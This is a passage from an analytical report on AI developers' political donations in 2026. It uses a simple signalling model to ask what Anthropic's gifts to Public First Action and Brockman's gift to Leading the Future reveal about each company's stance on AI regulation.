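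The effect of the money is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. Public First Action opposes preemption unless it comes with stronger federal safeguards, and it wants transparency rules that would bind Anthropic. If the group succeeds, Anthropic will face more regulation, which an opportunist would dislike. Anthropic also paid the $40 million itself and can't get it back.

However, some of the group's aims, such as chip export controls, would help Anthropic commercially, and Citation Needed notes that critics see Anthropic as pushing policies that benefit its business. Anthropic also announced both gifts when it could have given the money secretly, so it evidently wanted people to know. It had good reasons to be open, since a secret gift would have looked much worse if it had leaked, but a company seeking credit would also have announced the gifts.

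The preemption terms in Anthropic's leaked draft bill cast some doubt on how far the company shares the group's position. The gifts are good evidence that Anthropic wants AI regulation, but weaker evidence of how strict it wants that regulation to be.

### Whether losing makes the signal weaker

A donor decides before knowing the result, so a defeat doesn't make the gift any less costly. The campaign's chance of success when the donor gave matters more than the result.

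Suppose electing a candidate is worth $50 million to a sincere company and would cost an opportunist $50 million. Each can spend $10 million on the candidate, and being believed is worth $12 million to either. In a close race, the money raises the candidate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The sincere company gains $7 million by giving and the opportunist loses $3 million, so only the sincere company gives. If the candidate has no chance, or is certain to win, the money doesn't affect the result and both companies gain $2 million by giving, so a donation doesn't distinguish them. Donations in close races are therefore the most informative, even when the candidate loses.

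Defeats can weaken later signals, though. If companies conclude from the 2026 elections that AI money doesn't change results, an opportunistic company could fund a pro-regulation campaign in 2028 without much fear that it would succeed.

Anthropic gave its second $20 million four weeks after Bores lost. The donation's terms kept the money out of elections, so the defeat may not have been relevant, but the timing suggests that Anthropic wasn't only interested in being on the winning side.

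On the industry's side, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission of failure. Altman risked very little by saying it, because Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter and OpenAI's staff already disliked the group. He was also commenting on the spending's effectiveness, not the group's aims.

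### Whether an executive's gift speaks for the company

How much Brockman's gift reveals about OpenAI depends on Brockman's influence there and on whether the company acts the same way. As a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, Brockman presumably has influence. Lehane's advice to Leading the Future links the company more closely to the group, and both want federal law to override state rules on frontier AI.

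Some evidence also weighs against treating the gift as OpenAI's. In July, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes candidates supported by Leading the Future. OpenAI supported the Illinois law SB 315, including its audits. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo. That donation makes it more likely that their giving reflected their own politics, although it could also benefit a company that depends on the government's goodwill.

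The same rule has to apply to Brockman and Amodei. If Brockman's $25 million counts as OpenAI's money, then Amodei's $1 million counts as Anthropic's, and Anthropic's money did go into elections. If neither gift counts, OpenAI hasn't funded Leading the Future and Anthropic kept its own money out of campaigns for candidates.

Both gifts make more sense as evidence of how the executive will argue inside the company. Amodei's gift adds little evidence because Anthropic had already given $20 million to the same network, but Brockman's adds more because OpenAI's public position differs from that of the group Brockman funded. A legislator who wants to rely on OpenAI's support for a bill could ask whether Brockman also supports it.

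### Campaign money by developer

- Anthropic: gave $40 million to Public First Action, on terms that keep it out of elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to an affiliated super PAC.
- OpenAI: says it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, while its president and his wife gave $25 million to the industry's side.
- Google: no company gift to an opposing campaign found, though some employees gave to Public First.
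- Microsoft: no gift to an opposing campaign found.
- Meta: funded its own committees, which support the industry's side.
- xAI: no gift to an opposing campaign found.
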